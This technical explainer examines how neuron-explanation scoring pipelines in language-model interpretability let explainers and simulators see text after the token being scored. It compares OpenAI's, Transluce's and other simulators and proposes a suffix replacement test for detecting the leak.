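# Right-context leakage in simulation scoring of neuron explanations

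## What the neuron sees and how its explanation is scored

Simulation scoring measures how well a short description in plain English accounts for the behaviour of one neuron in a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. They then gave GPT-4 a description and some new text, without the neuron's real values, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would respond at each word. The score measures how closely the predictions track the real values.

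Right-context leakage is a flaw in some versions of this procedure. In a GPT-style model, a neuron's response to a word depends only on that word and the words before it. But the model that writes the description usually has the whole text in its prompt, and sometimes the model that makes the predictions does too. Either model can then use later words that could not have affected the neuron's response.

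### Tokens, neurons and features

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Submissions are due September 1st", which splits into eight tokens: "Sub", "missions", "are", "due", "September", a space, "1" and "st". The model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP part, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

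A neuron is one unit of an MLP. At every token it produces a single number, its activation, which for most neurons is close to zero on most tokens. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. If a neuron's activation is high only on the names of months, a person who looked at enough examples would call it a month neuron.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network, on the model's activations. It re-expresses them as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at any given token. Each entry in the list is called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature stands for just one thing. One SAE can have millions of features (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*), far more than people could label by hand, so researchers explain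 them with the same automated methods they use for neurons. What follows about neurons also applies to features.

### Why later text cannot change an activation

GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token. They wouldn't learn to predict it if they could copy it from one position to the right, so a causal mask prevents this. To compute the new vector at position $t$, attention takes a weighted average of information from different positions, and the mask sets the weight on every position after $t$ to zero.

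The restriction carries all the way up the stack. Write $h_t^0$ for the vector at position $t$ before the first layer. It depends on the token $x_t$ and on the number $t$. Layer $\ell$ then computes

$$h_t^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}\right).$$

After the first layer, the vector at $t$ depends on tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$ and on nothing else. Suppose the same is true at every position of some later layer. The next layer's vector at $t$ combines only vectors from positions 1 to $t$, none of which carries anything from beyond $t$, so it is true there too. The MLP brings in nothing from other positions. For any neuron in any layer, then,

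$$a_t = f(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The prefix of a token is all the tokens up to and including it, and the right context is everything after it. The function $f$ may be very complicated, but its only arguments are the tokens in the prefix. The same is true of an SAE feature, because a standard autoencoder works on the vector at one position at a time. Choi and colleagues build this into their definition of a neuron's activations on a text, which are its values on each of the text's prefixes.

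Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on "Submissions are due September 1st" and then on "Submissions are welcome from students". The first three tokens are the same, so every activation at those tokens is the same in both runs, apart from rounding error.

Changes to the text before a token do affect the neuron's activation on it, sometimes drastically. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the activations of SAE features on text snippets from Neuronpedia, a public database of such features. The median correlation with the stored values was 0.978 when the snippets included the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and 0.082 when they didn't. The prefix has to include everything the model received before the token being scored, even markers that a printed excerpt leaves out.

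(Some language models, BERT among them, have no causal mask. Their neurons depend on text in both directions, and the problem does not arise.)

### The explain, simulate and score loop

In the procedure of Bills and colleagues, an explainer model writes an explanation of a neuron in the subject model, and a simulator model uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

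The first step is to find text on which the neuron is active. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the subject model and picked, for each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. (Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the top 20 of 50,000 instead. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

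The explainer receives these excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short phrase based on the list. Lee and colleagues count about four times as many tokens in this format as in the plain text. They tried alternatives and recommend printing the excerpt normally, then listing the strongly activating tokens after it. Choi and colleagues also print the excerpt normally, but put brackets around those tokens. The explainer gets the complete excerpt in all of these formats, including the part after the peak activation.

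Next, the simulator receives the explanation and text that the explainer was not shown, and returns a value for each token. In the original design, this value is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator assigns to each. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that the simulation uses 5 to 10 new excerpts per neuron.

The last step compares two lists of numbers. Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation at token $t$ of sequence $s$, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the simulated one. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

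$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{\hat{a}}$ are the means over all scored tokens. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 is the score expected from guessing. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change $r$, so the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 need not match the neuron's units. Later systems have kept this measure; for example, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses it to score candidate explanations on held-out text.

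The sums run over all tokens of all sequences at once. That pooling is easy to overlook, and it gives a different number from computing a correlation for each sequence and averaging. Chen separates the pooled score into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\; r_w + \eta\,\hat{\eta}\; r_b$$

In the first part, $r_w$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each sequence's own mean, so it measures how well the simulator picks out the right tokens within a sequence. In the second, $r_b$ is the correlation between the sequence means, so it measures only how well the simulator predicts which sequences are active overall. The weights $\eta$ and $\hat{\eta}$ are the shares of the variation in the true and simulated values, respectively, that lie between sequences. A simulator can therefore score fairly well even if it cannot predict where in a sequence the neuron fires.

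### Why the test text mixes active and random sequences

How much that second part matters depends on the choice of test sequences. Random text alone works badly because neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong activation. If the true activations are the same at every token, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Atkinson and Feucht add that a neuron responding to several unrelated things may have no simple explanation across all text, and that the OpenAI team still wanted to know whether the method would work without that problem. A simple explanation fits top-activating text more easily.

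Scoring on top-activating text alone has the opposite fault, because it rates broad explanations too highly. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" when it follows "don't". If every test sequence contains "don't stop", the explanation "the word stop" scores as well as the correct one. Researchers add random sequences to penalize such explanations. Choi and colleagues give this reason explicitly, and score each description on the 20 most activating held-out sequences plus 5 random ones. OpenAI's scoring sets also combine top-activating and random sequences.

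Random excerpts are only a partial remedy. EleutherAI, a research group with its own open-source pipeline, objects that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation. That seems right, because few random excerpts contain the word, so they rarely lower the broad explanation's score.

Mixing the two kinds also creates large differences between sequences, which enter the score through the second term of the decomposition. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found that a predictor given only each sequence's true mean activation scores 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's published simulations score 0.160. The means come from the answers, so 0.288 is a ceiling for such predictors and not a fair comparison with GPT-4. Still, a pooled score of about 0.2 is weak evidence of skill at predicting single tokens, which is where the right context causes problems.

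### Two ways in for later text

In the earlier example, "Submissions are due September 1st", the second token is "missions", and the prefix at that point is "Submissions". The words that make the sentence about a deadline come later, so the activation at "missions" would be the same if the sentence were "Submissions are welcome from students".

Suppose a neuron fires on the word "Submissions" at the start of a sentence. Its strongest excerpts come from calls for papers, and each later gives a date. The explainer receives a list with a 10 beside "missions" and, a few lines further down, "September". It could easily write "submission deadlines". This explanation fits the excerpts but is wrong about the neuron, which cannot respond to a deadline mentioned later in the text. This error is the explainer's leak. It is hard to avoid because excerpts are selected by their peak activation at one token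 but also include the text after it.

The simulator's leak happens later, during scoring. Give the simulator the explanation "submission deadlines" and the complete sentence, and it will probably predict a high value at "missions". Give it the version that ends in "welcome from students" and it will probably predict a low one. The neuron's true value is the same in both. If the simulator receives only the prefix, it has the same input in the two cases and no grounds for telling them apart. With $e$ for the explanation and $n$ for the length of the text, the difference is between

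$$\hat{a}_t = g(e, x_1, \dots, x_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{a}_t = g(e, x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Only the first of these has the same arguments as the neuron, apart from the explanation itself.

A protocol can leak later tokens to the explainer but not to the simulator, or the reverse. OpenAI's explainer received whole excerpts, but Chen notes that the GPT-4 simulator behind the published scores had only the prefix at each token. Chen's own scorer, a commercial model named Jev, received the whole sequence. Whether a simulator has access to later tokens depends on details of the prompt and of how its predictions are extracted.

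Testing on held-out text guards against an explanation that fits only the excerpts it came from, but it doesn't protect against right-context leakage, because new excerpts have right context too. If calls for papers usually name a date, the new ones will too, so the false explanation can still pass.

Right-context leakage affects some neurons more than others. For the neuron that fires on "stop" after "don't", the deciding word comes first, so the subject model, the explainer and the simulator all have access to it. Problems arise with words whose meaning or role becomes clear only later in the text.

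### What the scores decide

Researchers use simulation scores to choose between explanations. Choi and colleagues had an explainer write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained a new explainer on the highest-scoring description for each neuron. They used the new explainer to label all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the best of 25 candidates for each. In such a system, a scoring error affects which descriptions people read and which ones the next explainer learns to imitate.

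Researchers also use scores to compare methods and models. OpenAI reported that more capable explainers produce higher-scoring explanations, that explanations score lower for larger subject models, and that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons have explanations scoring at least 0.8. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, Lee and colleagues raised the average score by 0.04, from 0.172 to 0.212, by simplifying the prompt. Choi and colleagues reported scores of 0.61 for their automated descriptions and 0.55 for human ones, a difference of 0.06.

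Comparisons between SAEs, often called dictionaries, rest on similar numbers and already call for caution. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanations. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. The study did not vary how much of the text the simulator received. If a leak shifted every score by the same amount, the rankings would not change, but a shift of a few hundredths on only one side would be enough to reverse a comparison like those above.

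## Checking whether a simulator can see later tokens

Most simulators are GPT-style language models with their own causal mask, so a prediction can depend only on what comes before it in the simulator's prompt. You can therefore check a protocol by finding where the simulator makes its prediction for a given token and seeing whether any of the text's later tokens come before that point. The simulator can use any that do, but it can't use tokens that appear only afterwards, even though they are in the prompt.

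OpenAI's automated-interpretability repository on GitHub contains three simulators, and not all of them pass this check. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the repository as code for generating, simulating and scoring explanations of neuron behaviour. The examples below use the explanation "submission deadlines" and the first four tokens of the earlier sentence, "Sub", "missions", "are" and "due". The token to score is "missions", so its right context is "are" and "due". The real prompts also contain instructions and worked examples from other neurons.

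### All-at-once simulation

The all-at-once prompt lists the text with one token per line and puts the word "unknown" after each:

```
Explanation: submission deadlines
Activations:
Sub         unknown
missions    unknown
are         unknown
due         unknown
```

At every position in its prompt, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) for the prompt itself. OpenAI's program requests no new tokens from the simulator, only the log-probabilities of the fifteen most likely tokens at each position in the prompt. At the slot after "missions", the program ignores the "unknown" in the prompt and reads the log-probabilities of the other candidates.

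The prediction is the weighted average mentioned earlier, taken over whichever of the numbers 0 to 10 are among those candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. With $p_k$ for the probability of the number $k$ at the slot after token $t$,

$$\hat{a}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_k}.$$

Suppose the simulator gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "0" a probability of 0.04, and "8" and "10" a probability of 0.03 each. The prediction excludes "unknown" and is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, which is (0.24 + 0.30) / 0.10 = 5.4.

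This works only if the model gives the numbers some probability, and a language model would normally predict another "unknown" after a run of them. OpenAI's worked examples deal with this by starting with "unknown" and switching to numbers partway through. In the example for "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", the numbers begin at the eleventh token of one text and the fourth token of the other. After a few such examples, the numbers could start at any slot.

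The probabilities at the slot after "missions" depend on the explanation, on "Sub" with its "unknown", and on "missions". The lines for "are" and "due" come later in the prompt, so the mask blocks them. All-at-once simulation is therefore prefix-only, even though the prompt contains the whole list. This depends on the simulator being causal, because a model without a mask could use the whole list at every slot.

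The layout has a minor defect that matters for testing. The simulator may split text into tokens differently from the subject model and sometimes merges a token with the line break before it. In that case OpenAI's program enters 0 for the token by default, so the 0 is neither a prediction nor a sign of leakage.

### Token-by-token simulation

Token-by-token simulation uses a separate prompt for each token and cuts the text off there. The four prompts for the example contain the texts "Sub", "Submissions", "Submissions are" and "Submissions are due". The prompt for "missions" is, in shortened form:

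```
Explanation: submission deadlines
Text: Submissions
Last token in the text: missions
Last token activation:
```

The simulator adds one token, and the program averages over the numbers 0 to 10 as before. The right context isn't in the prompt, so this method is prefix-only for any simulator, with or without a causal mask. It is slower because a text of 64 tokens needs 64 prompts.

A prefix-only simulator can still predict later tokens. Given "Submissions are", GPT-4 could well assign a high probability to "due", and that might affect the activation it predicts. This is not leakage, because the probability is the same whichever tokens actually follow. The subject model also predicts later tokens from the prefix.

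The all-at-once and token-by-token methods can give different scores even if neither leaks, because they use different layouts and, by default, different worked examples. In what seems to be a mistake, the token-by-token code's worked example of a single-token prediction pairs the explanation under test with a text and an activation from another neuron. This can't improve the simulator's predictions and may make them worse.

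### Simulation without log-probabilities

Both of these methods need log-probabilities, which many commercial models don't supply. Choi and colleagues say they couldn't use most proprietary models as simulators for this reason. OpenAI noted in a code comment that its own production interface had stopped returning log-probabilities. It then wrote a simulator that works from ordinary text output, and this is the simulator that leaks.

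Its prompt gives the complete list of tokens first:

```
Explanation: submission deadlines
Tokens without activations:
Sub
missions
are
due
Tokens with activations:
```

The simulator continues by copying the list from the top and writing a number after each token. When it predicts the number for "missions", the later tokens "are" and "due" are already in the list above. The causal mask doesn't hide them because it only blocks what comes later in the prompt. OpenAI's comment on this simulator describes each activation as a function of "all of the tokens in the sequence" and of the activations already written.

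The difference is easy to see if we write out what stands in front of the prediction for token $t$, leaving aside the instructions and worked examples. With $e$ for the explanation and $u$ for the word "unknown":

- All-at-once: $e,\; x_1, u,\; x_2, u,\; \dots,\; x_{t-1}, u,\; x_t$
- Token-by-token: $e,\; x_1, \dots, x_t$
- Logprob-free: $e,\; x_1, \dots, x_n,\; x_1, \hat{a}_1,\; \dots,\; x_{t-1}, \hat{a}_{t-1},\; x_t$

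Only the logprob-free line contains anything from $x_{t+1}$ onwards. It also contains the simulator's earlier predictions, $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_{t-1}$, each of which may already reflect later text.

In a later version of the code, which OpenAI's usage example runs on GPT-4o, the simulator replies in JSON. The prompt prints the whole document as running text and then lists its tokens, so the right context appears twice before the first prediction. The instructions also tell the simulator to pay special attention to what the explanation says about context and word order, and they don't limit this to the context before a token.

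Logprob-free simulation can also fail outright. In the earlier version, if the simulator changes, drops or adds even one token, the program discards the reply and records 0 for every token in the excerpt. The JSON version does the same if the reply isn't valid JSON or has the wrong number of entries. It doesn't compare the tokens, so a reply that skips one token and splits another in two passes, and every value in between is assigned to the wrong token. Both versions cap the length of the reply, at 1,000 tokens in one and 2,000 in the other, so a long excerpt can fail because the reply was cut short.

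These zeros usually lower the score if the failed excerpt is one of the neuron's top-activating ones, but they are almost exactly right if it is a random excerpt on which the neuron is silent. Scores probably drop most for neurons that fire on unusual symbols, because those symbols are hard to copy faithfully. Anyone comparing a logprob-free score with an all-at-once score should count the failed replies before attributing the difference to leakage.

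### Simulators from other groups

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce found the all-at-once method too slow for labelling hundreds of thousands of neurons, because only a large model could do the task from a prompt alone and the tabs and "unknown"s made the prompt long. They instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly. Its input is the neuron's description followed by the plain text. At each token of the text, the fine-tuned model predicts that token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token.

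When this simulator predicts the activation at "missions", it can see the description, "Sub" and "missions". Llama has a causal mask, so the simulator can't see later tokens unless fine-tuning removed the mask. The description also needs to come before the text, because otherwise the simulator would make its predictions before it had processed the description.

The training data were real activations. The team first trained a simulator on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,100 neurons. They used it to rank candidate descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, then trained a second simulator on the best ones. A simulator trained this way could learn patterns unavailable to a prompted model, such as that neurons described as responding to deadlines tend to be inactive on "Submissions" and active on "due". The training labels never depend on the right context, because the neurons that produced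 them don't depend on it.

Published descriptions of other simulators often don't make clear whether the simulator could see later tokens. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the explain, simulate and score loop to models that take images as well as text. In its workflow diagram, a text simulator receives text tokens and an explanation and returns an activation for each token. All three of OpenAI's simulators fit that diagram. They also fit the definition that van der Ben and colleagues give, in which a language model predicts token-level activations from the explanation. The term "token-level" doesn't specify how much text the model, in their case Google's Gemini Flash, had when it made its predictions.

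If the simulator is a chat model such as GPT-4o or Gemini, it is safer to assume a leak until someone has checked the prompt. The easiest way to get activations from one is to paste in the text and ask for a list of numbers, which is the logprob-free layout. To avoid the leak, the experimenter has to send a separate, shortened text for every token.

In most vision-language models, the image comes before the generated text, so it belongs to the prefix of every text token, and a text simulator without the image has less information than was available to the neuron. The prefix rule doesn't apply to the image tokens themselves, because an image encoder has usually mixed information from the whole picture before the language model receives any of it, so the vector for an early patch can already reflect later ones.

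Asking about one token at a time isn't enough either. Chen's scorer, Jev, doesn't write text. It assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of answers, so it can return an average level much as the all-at-once method does. Chen put a separate question to it for each token, but attached the full document to every question. This resembles token-by-token simulation and lacks the one feature that makes that method prefix-only, which is the cut. (Chen also ran an experiment with the cut.)

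### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced detection and fuzzing, two ways to score an explanation that take less compute than simulation. In both, a model reads a whole window of text and answers yes or no instead of predicting a number for every token. Only fuzzing has the mismatch, because the scorer judges marked tokens while seeing later text that could not have affected the neuron's activations on them.

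Detection presents a window and asks whether the feature is active anywhere in it. With $f$ for the feature's activation as before, the correct answer is

$$D(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_1, \dots, x_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t \le n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correct answer can depend on every token in the window, including the last, so the scorer may use all of the same text.

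The neuron that fires on "Submissions" has the wrong explanation "submission deadlines". On a window that reads "Submissions are welcome from students", the scorer will probably answer no when the right answer is yes, so the explanation correctly loses a point. On a call for papers with a date in it, the scorer will answer yes, which is right, but for a bad reason. Detection can't expose the mistake there because it doesn't test which token the neuron fired on. "September" would score about as well as "submissions" as an explanation of this neuron, provided the two words usually occur together.

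Detection therefore cannot replace simulation where position matters. Van der Ben and colleagues found it the most stable of the four metrics they compared, but it was still not very stable. When they redrew the examples for Pythia-160M, only about 18% of the variance in detection scores came from lasting differences between features. Their purity metric, in which a scorer labels each text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits the explanation, also rates whole texts, so it belongs with detection here.

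In fuzzing, the scorer sees a window with some tokens marked and judges whether they are examples of what the explanation describes. The text after the last marked token can't change whether the feature fired on any of them, but the scorer sees that text too. If "missions" is marked and the explanation is "submission deadlines", the scorer's answer can depend on how the sentence ends, just as a simulator's prediction can.

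Much of the text in a typical fuzzing window is right context. Chen examined the examples stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each example is a window of 17 tokens, and in 91.3% of the windows where the feature is active, its activation peaks on the middle token, with eight tokens after it.

Cutting each window after its last mark would remove the leak, but a scorer could then use window length instead of the explanation to tell active windows from inactive ones. In Chen's reconstruction, the marks in inactive windows are always in the same positions, so after the cut those windows would all be the same length, while active windows would mostly end near their middle token. Mark positions already allow a similar shortcut in uncut windows. On Chen's reconstruction, a rule that labels a window active whenever its middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy (the average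 of its accuracy on active and on inactive windows) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that Neuronpedia used.

The table below applies the check to each of these protocols.

| Protocol | Text available for the answer about a token | Can later tokens affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all-at-once | The list up to and including that token | No, if the simulator is causal |
| OpenAI, token-by-token | The text, cut off at that token | No |
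| OpenAI, logprob-free | The whole text, plus the simulator's own earlier predictions | Yes |
| Fine-tuned Llama simulator (Choi and colleagues) | The description, then the text up to that token | No, if the mask is intact |
| Jev, one question per token (Chen) | The whole text | Yes |
| Chat model asked for a list of activations | The whole text, in the usual layout | Yes |
| Fuzzing | The whole window, with marks | Yes |
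| Detection | The whole window | Yes, but they can affect the correct answer too |

### The suffix replacement test

Sometimes the prompt is not public, or the simulator is a commercial model whose workings nobody outside the company knows. It is still possible to test for a leak from the outside. A prefix-only simulator, like the neuron, must give the same value at a token whatever text follows it. The suffix replacement test measures how far a simulator departs from this:

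1. Choose an explanation, a text and a token $t$ that is not the last one in the text. Keep everything up to and including $t$.
2. Replace the tokens after $t$ with a different continuation of the same length. Make several such versions.
3. Run the simulator on the original text and on each version, with the same explanation and settings, and note its prediction at $t$ every time.
4. Average the absolute differences between the original prediction and the others, over all versions and all chosen tokens.
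5. Run the subject model on the same texts and do the same calculation with the neuron's real activations.

Write $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(K)}$ for the replacement continuations and $T$ for the set of chosen tokens. The result of step 4 is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|T|\,K} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\, \hat{a}_t(x_{\le t},\, x_{>t}) - \hat{a}_t(x_{\le t},\, y^{(k)}) \,\right|,$$

with a fresh set of continuations for each token. Suppose a simulator predicts 8 at "missions" when the sentence goes on "are due September 1st", 2 when it goes on "are welcome from students", and 5 for some third continuation. The differences are 6 and 3, so $\Delta$ is 4.5 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 10. For the neuron, the same calculation gives zero, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, the new text has altered the prefix, and the test needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions from it.

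The usual cause is tokenization. If "way" is added after "Sub", the tokenizer may produce the single token "Subway", and the original prefix no longer exists. Replacing token IDs instead of characters avoids this for the subject model. If the simulator accepts only plain text, it helps to cut the text where the next word begins with a space.

The test follows from causal masking and is not a published benchmark, so results must be judged against the simulator's own noise. Commercial models can return slightly different answers to the same prompt even on their most deterministic setting. Running the original text twice measures that variation, and only a $\Delta$ clearly above it points to a leak.

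Neurons are silent on most tokens and simulators mostly predict values near zero, so the average change over random tokens can be tiny even when the leak is severe. It is better to report a separate figure for the tokens on which the neuron is active. Choosing these tokens by the simulator's original predictions would bias the result, because unusually high predictions tend to fall when anything changes. Choosing them by the neuron's real activation avoids this bias, because that activation can't depend on the continuation.

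If replacing the continuation changes the prediction by more than noise, the simulator depends on later text, even if the replacement is gibberish. But gibberish is a poor guide to how much the leak matters on ordinary text. Continuations taken from other documents that contain the same words, or written by a language model from the prefix, are more realistic. Some should support the explanation and others should undermine it, because if every version of the sentence still mentions a deadline, a leaky simulator may predict 8 each time and appear to pass.

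Failed replies can also produce a false pass. When OpenAI's logprob-free simulator fails on both the original text and the altered text, it returns zeros for both, so the difference is zero. When it fails on only one, the difference looks like a large leak. Both kinds of case should be excluded from the average, and the number excluded should be reported.

For all-at-once and token-by-token simulation, replacing the tokens after $t$ should change the prediction by zero within noise, so the test is a check on the program. The most likely bug is a text cut one token too late. A second test can detect this by keeping the first token after $t$ and replacing only the tokens that follow it. If the change in the prediction disappears, the cut is off by one.

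## How later tokens enter the explanation itself

Switching to a prefix-only simulator does nothing about the explainer, which has read complete excerpts before scoring begins. Write $E$ for the explainer, and $x^{(i)}$ and $a^{(i)}$ for all the tokens and activations of excerpt $i$. With $m$ excerpts,

$$e = E\left(x^{(1)}, a^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}, a^{(m)}\right), \qquad \hat{a}_t = g(e, x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

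Even when the simulator $g$ is limited to the prefix, the explanation $e$ can include anything from the excerpts the explainer was given, including words that came after the neuron fired. If the explainer uses those words to write "submission deadlines", every prediction $g$ makes depends on that phrase.

The suffix replacement test can't detect this because it keeps the explanation fixed. To test the explainer, you would have to replace the text after the peak in its excerpts, recompute the activations and generate a new explanation. An explainer's wording also varies from run to run, so you would need several runs on each version to tell a real change from noise.

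### How much later text the explainer gets

The peak can fall anywhere in OpenAI's 64-token excerpts, so the explainer may get from 0 to 63 tokens of right context. Choi and colleagues don't centre the peak either. They sample web text in 65-token stretches and put a 30-token header in front, so that each stretch looks like a user's message to the chat model. They cut chat transcripts to 95 tokens, including the header.

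Some other pipelines cut a window around the peak activation. One of Neuronpedia's explanation methods, *np_max-act*, gives the explainer 24 tokens around the peak. Chen examined 17-token windows used for scoring, so Neuronpedia's explainers may not have received the same ones. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, also centres its scoring windows on the peak. EleutherAI's current pipeline, delphi, does not centre its windows on the peak by default.

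| Windows | Length in tokens | Position of the peak | Tokens after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's excerpts | 64 | Anywhere | 0 to 63 |
| Choi and colleagues, web text | 65, after a 30-token header | Anywhere | 0 to 64 |
| Neuronpedia, *np_max-act* explainer | 24 | Inside the window, with text around it | About 12 if centred |
| Neuronpedia, stored GPT-2 scoring runs | 17 | Ninth token in 91.3% of active windows | 8 |
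| SAEBench | 21 | Eleventh token (index 10, counting from 0) | 10 |
| delphi, default | 32 | Varies | 0 to 31 |

In windows centred on the peak activation, just under half of the text comes after the peak and so cannot affect it. In the other windows, that share varies by excerpt.

Much of the text after the peak activation does no harm. CSDN's *大语言模型的解释*, a Chinese-language summary of OpenAI's paper, reproduces a worked example from the explainer's prompt. In "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong", the activations are 3 on "together", 7 on "ness" and 1 on "town", and the model explanation is "phrases related to community". The phrase "in our town" comes after the peak and fits the explanation, but "togetherness" already suggests community. The right context misleads the explainer only when it supplies something that the prefix doesn't.

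### Accidents, whole phrases and predictions

An explanation can mention later text for different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes later text enters an explanation only because of which excerpts the explainer was shown. For example, the top excerpts for the neuron that fires on "Submissions" happened to come from calls for papers. Choi and colleagues give their explainer 10 to 20 excerpts, compared with OpenAI's five, but the extra excerpts would help only if they came from different kinds of document.

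In other cases the neuron fires partway through a word or phrase, and the explainer names the whole word or phrase. Choi and colleagues print five candidate descriptions of a neuron in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The highest-scoring one, at 0.86, lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Another, which scores 0.08, describes mentions of stability and reliability and gives "stable" as an example. At "stab" the neuron can't depend on how the word will end, and in one excerpt the word is the Italian "stabilito" ("established"). Scoring several candidates was enough to discard the bad description here, but the case was easy because other excerpts contain words like "able" and "obtain", which are unrelated to stability.

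Phrases are harder to judge. One neuron on Neuronpedia fires on "Brief" in *A Brief History of Time*, "Silence" in *The Silence of the Lambs* and "Met" in *How I Met Your Mother*. An explainer's written reasoning describes the pattern as "famous title prefixes followed by their next word". This could be roughly right, since "How I Met" is already a strong hint of the title and a language model may well have a neuron for the openings of famous titles. But "A Brief" is a much weaker hint. If the neuron fires just as strongly in "A Brief Guide to Accounting", the explainer used the right context to infer that fame mattered.

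Testing a neuron on new text can settle such questions. A commenter on Neuronpedia tested one on a sentence about characters in the game *Diablo*, including "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder". The neuron fired on "the" in both names, but only very weakly in the second. The cause of the difference must be earlier in the sentence, perhaps the names themselves, because "Archangel" and "Elder" come after "the" and can't affect the neuron's activation there.

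Finally, some neurons help to predict the next token, and for these the following text is real evidence of what the neuron does. The standard example comes from Miller and Neo's *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), which describes a neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large that pushes the model towards "an" as its next word. (Lecture slides from National Taiwan University identify it as neuron 892.)

After "I climbed the apple tree and picked", the next word could well be "an", so a neuron that predicts "an" should be active on "picked". In another text it might be active on "was" or "with". The excerpts would show peaks on unrelated words, and their clearest common feature would be the "an" that often came next. An explainer that couldn't see the later tokens might find no pattern.

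The weights show the same role without any text. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector $w$, multiplied by its activation, to the vector at that position. At the end of the network, the model compares the result with a vector $u_v$ for each possible next token $v$ and gives each a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Leaving aside the later layers and the final rescaling, the neuron changes the logit of $v$ by

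$$a_t\,(w \cdot u_v).$$

For the "an" neuron, this product is large when $v$ is "an". The contexts that activate the neuron are harder to describe than the one word it predicts, because different attention heads can detect different contexts and activate the same neuron. A full description of those contexts might be a long list.

Even here, the neuron doesn't respond to the actual next word. Through the prefix, though, it can follow the model's own probability for "an",

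$$p(x_{t+1} = \text{"an"} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

If a neuron's activation tracks the probability that "an" comes next, the actual next word is a good clue to that probability because language models often predict correctly. "Active where 'an' is likely to come next" is a better explanation of such a neuron than "active before 'an'", which suggests that the activation depends on a word that isn't in the neuron's input.

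In 2023, Dan Mossing, working with Bills and colleagues, ran experiments on next-token explanations and on baselines that predict a neuron's activation from the current token. One baseline is a lookup table that, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, stores the neuron's average activation for each token. Such a table should do badly on a neuron like the one for "an", which fires on many different words but only in the right contexts.

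OpenAI suggested only that GPT-2 XL's later layers, where scores are low, may be harder to explain. It did not attribute the low scores to next-token neurons, although that would be a natural explanation because these layers are closest to the output. Scores don't fall steadily with depth in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that average scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. *NeuronScope*, which tested four layers of the same Llama family's 8B model, reports 0.508 at layer 5, 0.390 at layer 10, 0.516 at layer 20 and 0.411 at layer 31. These are different models and explainers, but the results don't fit a steady decline caused by next-token neurons.

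### Telling the explainer to ignore later words

The simplest correction is an instruction in the explainer's prompt. *NeuronScope* uses GPT-4o as its explainer, and its first prompt includes a note that "neuron activations can only depend on words before the word it activates on" and that the description must not depend on words that come after.

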